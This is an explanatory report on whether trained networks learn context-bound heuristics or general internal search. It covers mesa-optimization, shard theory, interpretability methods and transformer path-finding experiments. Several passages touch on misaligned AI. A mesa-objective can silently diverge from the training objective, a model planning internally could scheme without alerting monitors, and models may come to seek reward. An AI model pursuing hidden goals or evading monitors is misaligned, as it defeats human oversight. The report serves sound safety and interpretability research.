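# Context-bound heuristics or general internal search: what trained neural networks learn

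## The question and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often billions. Training changes those parameters in small steps until the network's outputs score well on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or choosing a chess move. Engineers choose the task, the data and the training procedure, but not the method the trained network uses to reach its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what such models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

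There are two broad accounts of how a trained network chooses its outputs. It may have learned many heuristics, which are rules that map features of a situation to an output without working out any consequences. Such rules tend to be context-bound, meaning they are active or useful only in situations like those in which training reinforced them. Or the network may run a search, which generates several candidate actions or sequences of actions and compares them before choosing one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to favour forks purely from their shape on the current board, or it could work out the opponent's replies and what the knight captures next. Both methods would often produce the same move. A network could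 also combine them, for example by using heuristics to decide which candidates to search first.

Shard theory predicts that training produces many influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. Research on mesa-optimization examines when a trained model would run an optimization process to pursue its own objective. Which account is right matters for catastrophic risk because a search that accepts any goal could turn a bad goal into many dangerous strategies at once, including ones that training never rewarded. If models instead learn separate heuristics, dangerous abilities would more likely develop piece by piece. The answer also matters for oversight. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a language model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting monitors.

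### A route with three junctions

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a depot and turns left or right at each of three junctions. There are 2^3 = 8 possible sequences of turns, each ending at a different address. During training the robot always goes to the bakery, which it reaches by turning left, then right, then right again.

Training might leave the robot's network with a lookup rule of three stored entries: left at the first junction, right at the second and right at the third. Or it might leave a model of where each turn leads, which for this small map takes fourteen facts (2 + 4 + 8), plus a procedure for choosing a route. The procedure follows all eight sequences of turns through the model, compares each end point with the destination and outputs the sequence that matches. As long as every delivery goes to the bakery, nobody watching the robot could tell which of the two it has learned.

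Now the destination changes to the pharmacy, at the end of left-right-left. The lookup rule still takes the robot to the bakery. If the rule also takes the address as an input, the pharmacy matches no stored case, but the network will still output some turn, perhaps the one that goes with the most similar address. The search needs no new training. It compares the same eight end points with the new destination and returns left-right-left. However, the search depends on its model. If a street is closed and the model isn't corrected, the search may send the robot toward the barrier.

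More entries would repair the lookup rule, and three for each of eight addresses makes only 24. But an experiment with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A table with one entry for every pair of position and destination would need about 21 million entries, while a model of the city would need only the streets.

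Psychologists draw the same contrast in people and animals. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes habits as values cached in a look-up table, which take little computation to use but are inflexible, and planning as intensive computation over a causal model that can adapt quickly when the environment changes. A standard way to tell them apart is to change the value of a reward after the action has become established, much like moving the robot's destination. *Motivational control of habits* classes an action as habitual if it is insensitive to this change.

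Testing the robot on a new address is not decisive, because some rules handle new destinations without comparing anything. One such rule is to take whichever turn points most nearly toward the address. It would work for the pharmacy and most other addresses, and would fail mainly where the correct road first leads away from the destination. So a robot that can reach a new address has something better than a table of turns to the bakery, but it isn't necessarily searching.

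### Why behaviour does not settle it

Success at a task can be very weak evidence of what a network has learned. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. With a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, produces a legal move in more than 99% of states.

A network can also fail tests despite having learned an accurate map, as the taxi experiment by Vafa and colleagues turned out to show. They trained networks to predict the next turn of taxi rides through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the outputs contained impossible streets and flyovers, and performance broke down when they forced detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true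 map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the inside of one of these networks, trained on random walks, and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy. They traced the illegal turns mostly to interference between overlapping representations of different intersections, which grew worse on rides much longer than those in training.

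The same network favours turns that lead towards the destination, using what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass", a representation of the destination's direction from the current intersection. This is close to the pointing rule above. It does not require comparing routes, though an observer who saw only taxis arriving at new addresses might well have guessed that the network compares them.

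### The parts of a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and a forward pass is one complete run of the network. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) per forward pass, then runs again with that token added to its input. Experiments on a single forward pass can show what a network computes without intermediate text, but not what it could do over thousands of passes using the text it has already generated.

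Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each position in the input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory. If $h$ is the stream when it enters a layer, the layer computes (leaving out some rescaling)

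$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions, and the $\mathrm{MLP}$ part transforms the information at each position separately. The fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can perform, and therefore how deep a search within it could run. Finding the layer where a piece of information first appears helps locate a computation but does not explain it.

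An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside the attention part. For each position, it computes weights over the other positions and copies in information according to those weights. For example, a head might copy the name of a landmark to the end of a sentence, where the network uses it. The weights show where information could have travelled, but they are a poor guide to what mattered for the output. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that they correlate only weakly with causal importance.

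A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries a state from one step to the next, which suits a procedure that refines a plan gradually. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and performs three rounds of computation before every move. Networks of this type play better with extra rounds. This suggests planning, but Bush and colleagues did not treat it as proof, since other mechanisms might produce the same improvement.

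### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations, such as the turn that the robot will take at its third junction. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also work out the answer by itself, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the warning that complex probes may infer features that the network does not use. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with a baseline, such as a probe that sees only the raw input. Even when a simple probe beats its baseline, the network may not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on; a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning. A failed probe does not prove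 that the information is absent either, since the network may encode it in a form that the probe cannot detect.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to test how that part affects the output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the network completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", which the network normally completes with "Rome", but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

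*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the direction of the swap determines what is tested. Putting activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether they are necessary. Restoring one component changes nothing if the job needs two, and corrupting one changes nothing if another can do the job alone. Swaps in either direction test only what differs between the chosen inputs, so the two landmark prompts, which are both in English, cannot reveal how the network recognises English.

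Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what depends on it. When Beckmann and colleagues ablated the goal compass, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. This is good evidence that the compass handles navigation and something else keeps the turns legal. Ablation can overstate a component's role, because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from it. It can also understate that role, because backup components may take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backups and cite a case in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

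Steering changes the activations in a chosen direction to alter the output. When the compass was held at a chosen bearing, the taxi followed it over twelve moves with a median deviation of about 18 degrees. This is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it does not fully explain the mechanism. Steering is much less dependable in language models. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which a common type of steering pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may fail because the chosen direction overlaps with unrelated features or because the change pushes activations outside their normal range, so the representation may still matter even when steering fails.

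### Five tests

Claims that a network "looks ahead" or "searches" vary considerably in strength. The five tests below are ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest. This ordering is specific to this report rather than standard in the field.

1. A probe can read information about the future from the activations. At the first junction, it recovers the robot's third turn. A lookup rule could pass, since a robot that always goes to the bakery has a perfectly predictable third turn.
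2. That information causes the present output. If researchers alter the represented third turn, the first turn changes to suit. This is look-ahead: the use of a representation of future states or moves to choose the present output.
3. The network compares several alternatives. It represents both left-right-right and left-right-left, and making one look worse shifts the choice to the other. Only here does the word "search" apply.
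4. The same mechanism serves different situations. The components that find the bakery also find the pharmacy, and still work from another depot.
5. The mechanism accepts new goals in new domains. The machinery that plans deliveries can also take a goal in, say, scheduling or chess and return a plan for it. This is general-purpose search.

The tests are ordered by ambition, but passing a later test does not always mean passing the earlier ones. A compass works for many destinations, which satisfies test 4, but it does not make the comparison that test 3 requires. A network can also reuse a mechanism without using it all the time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar internal mechanisms for moves at different distances into the future, but how much the network looked ahead varied strongly with the position on the board. An experiment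 confined to a single game cannot show that a network passes test 5, however well the network plays.

Authors use "planning" for different rungs of this ladder. Some earlier work on language models, which Hanna and Ameisen criticise, counted successfully decoding future text as planning, which is test 1. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", but "is" would have come next anyway, so this would probably not count. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar criterion. Suppressing the representation must change the next word and at least one later word on the way to the planned one, and must remove the planned word itself. Both definitions correspond to test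 2, since neither requires rival plans. Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and be guided by them when it acts. The following chapters use "planning" in this stricter sense, except when discussing a cited author's own usage.

The meaning of "search" is also unsettled. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody has a clear idea of what "search" covers, and that the range of search algorithms seems much wider than the usual examples. A trained network might compare alternatives in a way no one has thought to probe for, so failing to find search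 is weaker evidence than finding it.

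## What theory predicts: general search or shards

Training keeps networks that score well, so a theory of what networks learn has to explain which kinds score well and which of those training can reach. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues made the best-known case for search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimizer, because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that do well on a base objective. If the network it finds also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and the criterion it searches by the mesa-objective.

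Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and the two can differ without any sign during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might be searching for doors or for red things, and it would earn the same reward either way until someone put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes being an optimizer from being the product of one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the searching. A trained network could likewise be highly effective with all of the searching done during training.

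### Why varied tasks might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) still under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. A given level of performance needs some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the network in advance, or the network can supply some by narrowing the set itself each time it meets a problem. For tic-tac-toe, training can supply all the bits, because a few simple rules give perfect play. In 2019 they thought this was generally better for many existing models, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

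Variety changes the balance. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of optimization at run time costs $f(x)$ of them. Training must spread the remainder over all $N$ situations, whereas the network can apply its $x$ bits to whichever situation it faces. Each situation therefore gets

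$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

This is largest when one more bit of run-time search takes exactly $N$ bits of training, or $f'(x)=N$, provided that training supplies enough bits to reach that point. The more situations there are, the more search is worth building. For example, let $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$ (an arbitrary choice). With two situations, the best network does one bit of search, and each situation gets 50.5 bits, barely more than the 50 it would get without search. With twenty, all 100 bits of training go into building search, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 5.

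The model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy, which rules out heuristics that transfer. The compass inside the taxi network works for thousands of destinations, so the effective $N$ for that network is far smaller than the number of destinations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that $N$ is vague, since one can divide an environment into situations in many ways. The model supports the claim that search helps when situations share little that a simple rule could exploit, which is narrower than the claim that search helps whenever tasks vary.

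Their other main argument is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a procedure for finding routes can be far shorter than a stored list of them, as with the taxis in Manhattan. In a long enough maze, even the turns of a single path take up more space than a procedure for solving any maze. If the pressure towards simplicity were strong enough, training on one large maze could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes. Chess has far more positions than any network could store, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that learned to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

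They also suggest that a network trained to predict people could learn to search. People plan, so predicting what they do or write may require some model of planning, which the network could then use to choose its own outputs.

### Search without trying everything

In a discussion beneath Ivan Vendrov's 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defined general search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. He rejected the idea that search has to mean listing complete plans and testing them one by one, which he considered a very inefficient method. He pointed out that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

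Someone planning a trip to the supermarket first looks for a free hour, ignoring every constraint except time. Then they pick a shop close to where they will be, and only after that do they think about getting the frozen food home before it melts. They do this instead of comparing thousands of schedules. Computer scientists call this relaxing a problem, which means dropping some of the constraints, solving the easier version, and using its solution as a guide to the full one.

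Relaxation, which means removing some of a problem's constraints, can produce heuristics mechanically. If the walls of a maze are removed, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. The algorithm A* uses the length of that line, $h$, to decide where to explore next. For each square at the edge of the explored region, it adds $h$ to the number of steps taken to reach it, $g$, and continues from the square with the lowest total. If two squares are both three steps from the start, but one is five units from the exit in a straight line and the other nine, their totals are 8 and 12, so A* tries the nearer one first. If walls then force a detour that pushes the total above 12, A* goes back to the other square. Removing walls can't lengthen the shortest path, so $h$ never overestimates the remaining distance, and A* still finds the shortest route while skipping much of the maze.

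General-purpose search can be efficient even though it needs heuristics, which are specialised (straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate). A system that can relax problems can generate new heuristics wherever there are constraints to drop. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most road trips, whatever the destination, and a busy person does well to look for a free hour first whether they are planning a holiday or a workout. A network could learn such heuristics once and use them for many goals.

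Search is also recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner might first find a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different end point. A search can call itself on these subproblems only if it accepts any end point, rather than having Seattle built in. Wentworth argues that this favours general machinery even in a system with only one final goal.

### What search costs a network

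Vendrov objects that simplicity means something different to a programmer than it does in training. A standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, however long that program takes to run. Search does very well by this measure, but so does bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting procedure, and it is too slow to be useful in practice.

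A network has the opposite constraints. Engineers fix its size and number of layers before training. Vendrov gives the example of a computation limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimizes for the best approximate solution within such limits. A shorter description gives the network little or no advantage, but any operations it uses to examine alternatives are unavailable for improving a direct guess.

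Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected a preference for short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers and a preference for fast computation to work against them. They thought memory would favour mesa-optimizers, since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a search. They also argued that training could fail to find a search algorithm even if the finished version would be excellent. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small local improvements, and a search algorithm might need many working parts before it improves the score at all.

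Researchers disagree about how strongly training favours compactness. The usual argument is about volume. If a behaviour depends on only some of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value, so many parameter settings produce that behaviour and training is more likely to land on one of them. Vendrov replied by asking what the short description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, was supposed to be. He thinks gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, a measure of size, which need not have short descriptions. The volume argument is also incomplete, because complicated behaviours are vastly more numerous and together could fill nearly all of the parameter space, even if each takes up less of it than any simple behaviour does.

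The two kinds of simplicity may still be related. Some mathematical work suggests that networks with fewer independent internal features sit in broader regions of low error, which are easier for training to find. This would be a reason to expect trained networks to use fewer features, but it would not show that the solution with the fewest features is a search.

Evolution produced human brains that plan, but this is weaker evidence for the compactness argument in AI than it first appears. The genome is much too small to list the brain's connections, which puts heavy pressure on evolution to find compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly. Both Vendrov and Hubinger's group agree that this difference could matter.

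Vendrov allowed that training might produce search when a task has few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. His claim was also limited to processes that evaluate many candidates. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference, so it responds to a goal without searching, and training could well produce complex, layered versions of this. He gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of skill without search, and thinks it very likely does not evaluate many possibilities before acting. By contrast, DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero has a hand-written search procedure and considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves.

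Wentworth partly persuaded Vendrov, who accepted that general methods of generating heuristics, such as relaxation, are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks despite the resources it uses. Vendrov added Wentworth's reply to the caveats in his essay. But he still rejected the compactness argument, and he thought recursion would favour search only in recurrent networks, where one set of weights can handle a problem and then its subproblems. Within a single forward pass, a transformer would need another copy of the search machinery for each level of recursion, though a language model that writes out its reasoning can reuse the same copy.

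They also disagreed about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates candidates, which is test 3. Wentworth's definition is closer to test 5, because it concerns the range of problems a process accepts and leaves open how it solves them. Vendrov finds it strange to call Gauss–Jordan elimination search, because this method for solving systems of linear equations calculates the answer directly, without comparing candidates. A network that worked like that across many domains would be as flexible as Wentworth expects but would fail test 3.

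### How reinforcement could build a shard

Shard theory starts from the learning process and focuses on what each reward changes. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, proposed it in 2022 to explain how people come to have values, and they aimed to apply it to AI. They assumed that most circuits in the brain start out more or less random, that the brain constantly learns by predicting what it will experience next, and that some hard-wired circuits deliver reward.

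Suppose a baby has one such circuit, which delivers reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and drink from it. The reward strengthens whatever led up to it, and after enough repetitions she reflexively reaches for a pouch when one is in the centre of her view. This simple heuristic does nothing when the juice is out of sight.

Meanwhile, the baby has been building a model of the room through prediction, and eventually she can represent a pouch as being behind her. If she then happens to turn round and sees the pouch, the old reflex fires and she gets her juice. The reward now strengthens turning round as well, specifically when her model places juice behind her. Later, she can use the model to predict the effects of a movement, and reward strengthens her tendency to make movements that she predicts will bring juice into view. She is now planning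 in a crude way, and a complete planning algorithm never had to appear all at once. This is a possible answer to the reachability problem, since each addition brings reward on its own.

The juice shard is the collection of influences on the baby's decisions that grew out of these similar episodes. It is most active in situations like those in which it formed. Other rewards form other shards, perhaps including one for the company of friendly adults. When several shards are active, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely, which Pope and Turner call bidding. The shards share one world model and one planner, rather than being small agents with their own models of the world. The planner has to settle on a plan, because a baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and the adult gets neither. Reinforcement tends to remove such dithering.

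The juice shard bids for juice. The baby never based a decision on whether it would activate her sugar circuit, so reward had no such reasoning to strengthen. On this account, she could grow up, learn exactly how her reward circuitry works and still not want to stimulate it with a wire, because she would then drink less juice.

Pope and Turner's shard theory explains some behaviour that would be puzzling in a person with one fixed set of preferences, such as avoiding the sweets aisle in a supermarket. Such a person could walk down the aisle and still choose whether to buy any. Avoiding it makes sense if seeing sweets would activate one influence on behaviour, and a different influence that is active now can plan to prevent that. Other findings fit the theory less well. Rats deprived of salt will approach cues for extremely salty water, which a hard-wired drive would predict better than past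 reinforcement would. Many human values are also partly heritable. The theory allows for this, for instance through inherited differences in how a brain region learns, but did not predict it.

### What reward does to a network

In an artificial network, one can write down what "strengthening" means. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) deals with policy-gradient methods. After the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, a simple method of this kind changes the parameters $\theta$ by

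$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action, $b$ is the average reward and $\alpha$ is a small step size. An action that brought more reward than usual becomes more likely in that situation. The reward sets the size and direction of the change, but the network doesn't have to receive it as an input. Turner therefore compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network, and denies that it is automatically the network's goal.

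Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens responses such as grabbing when a trash detector is active. Even if the AI later works out what the button does, its training up to then has not strengthened the pursuit of button presses. He grants that some algorithms guarantee a reward-maximizing policy, but only if the agent explores everything, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

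The juice story also simplifies how reward reinforces behavior. Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he corrected this, saying it is not true in general. For example, suppose a network has a trash detector and a blue-wall detector, both with an activation of 1, and their weights on the decision to grab are 2 and 0. The network grabs with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. If a reward follows, the gradient for each weight is its detector's activation times $(1-0.88)$, so both weights rise by the same amount, even though the blue-wall detector had no effect on the decision.

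Later grabs in blue rooms without trash would undo the mistake, because they earn less than the average reward. If a detector is inactive, its weight does not change. So training still ties behaviour to features of the situations in which the network was rewarded, much as shard theory predicts. But knowing which computations produced a network's rewarded actions isn't enough to predict what it will learn.

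### What a shard would be inside a network

Shard theory is much less definite about what to look for in a trained model. In machine-learning terms, a shard could be one of many loosely coupled subnetworks, each producing a behaviour that earned reward in the past. The more closely the current situation resembles the rewarded ones, the higher the score $z_i$ that subnetwork $i$ gives to its behaviour. The subnetworks then compete through a function such as the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

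$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the baby's juice subnetwork gives a score of 2 and the subnetwork for friendly adults gives 1.5, she goes for the juice with probability 62%. If she has just eaten and the juice score drops to 0.5, the probability falls to 27%, without any part of the network predicting the result of either behaviour.

A network might instead do most of its processing on the input, settle on one interpretation of the situation and produce one response, so that no behaviours compete. Or each reward might slightly adjust the entire network and leave no separable parts. Image-recognition networks look more like this last case, since their later features draw on many shared earlier ones. Researchers have found circuits in transformers that are more self-contained, such as one that continues a repeated sequence, but they understand only a small part of what these models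 compute.

Shard theory's main weakness is that it lacks a mechanistic definition. It offers no procedure for identifying shards in a network and doesn't specify what form bids take or how a planner combines them. This makes the theory hard to distinguish from the assumption, already common among machine-learning researchers, that networks are bundles of heuristics. It does add to that assumption a description of how simple influences could link up and grow into planning, but it gives little detail about the stages between reflexes, such as reaching for juice, and sophisticated shards that negotiate with one another. Turner later moved on to experiments, and took a maze-solving network as evidence that several situational influences do form.

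Shard theory allows for planning. The juice shard eventually uses a model of the world, and Turner holds that an agent made of shards can rely heavily on predicted consequences. But he doubts that such an agent contains one cleanly defined search that serves the same objective in every situation. Wentworth's general-purpose search differs from the kind Turner doubts, because it takes its goal as an input. An agent could therefore have a single general planner and a shifting set of shards that supply its goals. The planner would then matter more than the shards for predicting which plans a model can find.

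*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) keeps the idea of context-activated patterns and adds a reason narrow ones might become less influential. Suppose an AI enters a new training environment where it has no tailored heuristic but can predict which actions would score well. Each time this happens, training strengthens whatever general motivation leads it to take those actions, but not its narrow heuristics. The essay compares this to how language models learn general patterns of text, which help with many passages, more readily than they memorize single passages.

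The argument depends on how varied the incentives in training are. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one motivation for each may be enough. Narrow heuristics are also faster, although a system with a general motivation could use them too. The model describes motivations only to predict behaviour, so it doesn't specify whether a general motivation would work through search. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model also omits the effect of reflection and deliberation, which could change an AI's motivations without further training.

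### Search made of heuristics

The heuristics hypothesis, proposed in 2024, narrows the difference between the two accounts. It holds that everything a network does, including planning, consists of simple learned functions, such as lookups, logical rules and small sums, that feed into other functions in later layers. The delivery robot's search could work this way. Some rules would store the address that each sequence of turns leads to. Others would activate when a stored address matched the destination, and a final set would pass on the turns that lead there. Together, these rules would compare eight routes and choose one, even though each rule only maps an input to an output.

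This is plausible but very hard to refute, because any computation can be broken into small enough pieces. A computer's logic gates are easy to understand individually, but that doesn't make its programs easy to understand. The hypothesis rules something out only if its supporters restrict the pieces, for instance by requiring that each depends on fewer than five earlier ones. It also implies that a search would contain heuristics, so finding them in a network does not count against search. To tell whether the network is searching, one has to find out whether the heuristics feed into a comparison that many goals share or affect the output separately.

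### What would favour each view

The two views make different predictions on the five tests, though they differ much more on the later ones.

| Test | One general search | Context-bound influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A probe reads future information | Expected | Also expected, at least on familiar tasks |
| 2. That information changes the present output | Expected wherever looking ahead helps | Expected in some contexts and absent in others |
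| 3. The network compares alternatives | Altering a plan's predicted outcome changes the choice, even if all the cues stay the same | Altering the cues changes the choice, while altering a predicted outcome often does not |
| 4. One mechanism serves different situations | Ablating it does damage in many kinds of situation | Each ablation harms some situations and spares others |
| 5. The mechanism accepts goals in new domains | Swapping in a new goal redirects plans in several domains | Each domain needs its own intervention |

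Test 3 is easy to misjudge, because competing influences can look like a comparison of plans. In the softmax example, weakening the juice subnetwork makes the other behaviour more likely, which would also happen if the baby had compared two plans and found one worse. To tell these apart in the delivery robot, a researcher would have to leave every cue for the bakery in place and change only where the network represents the road as leading. Even then, a positive result would be compatible with shard theory, which allows for planning, so Tests 4 and 5 matter most for deciding between the theories.

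The arguments of Hubinger's group and Vendrov's caveats both imply that search is more likely when a network can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, and when its task varies a great deal between instances and offers few shortcuts. Even sceptics half expect search under those conditions, so finding it there would be weak evidence that it is widespread. But if researchers looked carefully and didn't find it, that would count heavily against the view that training tends to produce general search.

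## Controlled experiments: can transformers learn to search a graph?

Finding a path through a randomly generated graph is a nearly ideal test of search, because the problem varies endlessly and offers few shortcuts. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. The model receives a list of edges, a source node and a target node, and has to output the first step of a route from the source to the target. Node names are random numbers that change with every example, so the model can't learn a fixed map, as the taxi network did with Manhattan. The nodes also have no positions in space, so the model can't choose a step by heading in the target's direction. Researchers can control how far the target lies from the first choice, and so how far ahead the model has to look.

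### A star with three branches

A star graph has the source node at its centre and $k$ branches, each a chain of $m$ further nodes. The target is the last node of one branch, and the model has to name the first node of that branch. Suppose $k=3$ and $m=3$, and the branches are

7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0.

The model doesn't see them laid out like this. It gets the nine edges in random order, perhaps

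6–0, 7–5, 9–4, 1–8, 7–2, 3–6, 2–9, 5–1, 7–3,

with 7 as the source and 8 as the target. The candidates for the first step are 2, 5 and 3. Each of them appears in exactly two edges, one that leads to 7 and one that leads away, and each begins a branch of the same length. Nothing near the source favours any of them, so a model that looks only there will be right a third of the time.

Tracing back from the target is easier than following all three branches outwards, which would require the model to keep track of three chains at once. The target, 8, appears in only one edge, 1–8. The only other edge containing 1 is 5–1, and 5 is next to the source, so the answer is 5. With $m=2$, a single lookup would have been enough, so the interesting cases start at $m=3$.

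Tracing back is a form of look-ahead, but it never compares candidates, so a network that solves star graphs this way would pass test 2 but not test 3.

### Why ordinary training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to write out the whole path, which in the example would be 7, 5, 1, 8. As is standard for language models, they gave the model the correct path so far and scored its prediction of the next node. With up to 200,000 training graphs, the models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right branch no more often than chance. This happened with transformers and with Mamba, a recurrent architecture, and starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help.

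The training method revealed most of the answer. Once the model has seen 7 and 5, it can get the next node by finding the other edge that contains 5, and the same lookup gives every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. To check for it, they gave trained models a randomly chosen first node. The models followed that branch to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

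That leaves only the first node as a training signal for looking ahead, and this signal is very weak by itself. Suppose each step back from the target could use any of ten operations, only one of which is right. Three steps allow 1,000 combinations, and six allow a million. A combination with one mistake usually scores no better than one that is wrong throughout, so the score doesn't show when the model is close to the right combination.

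When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the path, so that the model had to write 8, 1, 5, 7, even models trained from scratch learned the task, because each node could now be found from the one before with a single lookup. So the architecture could carry out the procedure, and the failure came from what training rewarded. Other training objectives also help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduces the original failure and reports that models trained to predict several nodes at once overtake ordinary ones as the training data grows. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next internal state had close to 100% success on every star tested.

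### A circuit that climbs from the goal

Researchers have examined the internals of two of the transformers that did learn to find paths. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained the first, a six-layer model, on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

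The network searches backwards from the goal. For each edge, the first layer attaches the start node's name to the end node. This layer also copies the goal to the position where the model will write its next output. In each later layer, an attention head attends to the edge that ends at the current node and copies in that edge's start node. This moves the search one level up the tree, so five such layers can climb five edges.

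Brinkmann and colleagues tested this causally, which gives much stronger evidence than a probe could. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between two trees with the same node in that position. They made such swaps for every head, and the network kept nearly all its performance for paths of up to five edges.

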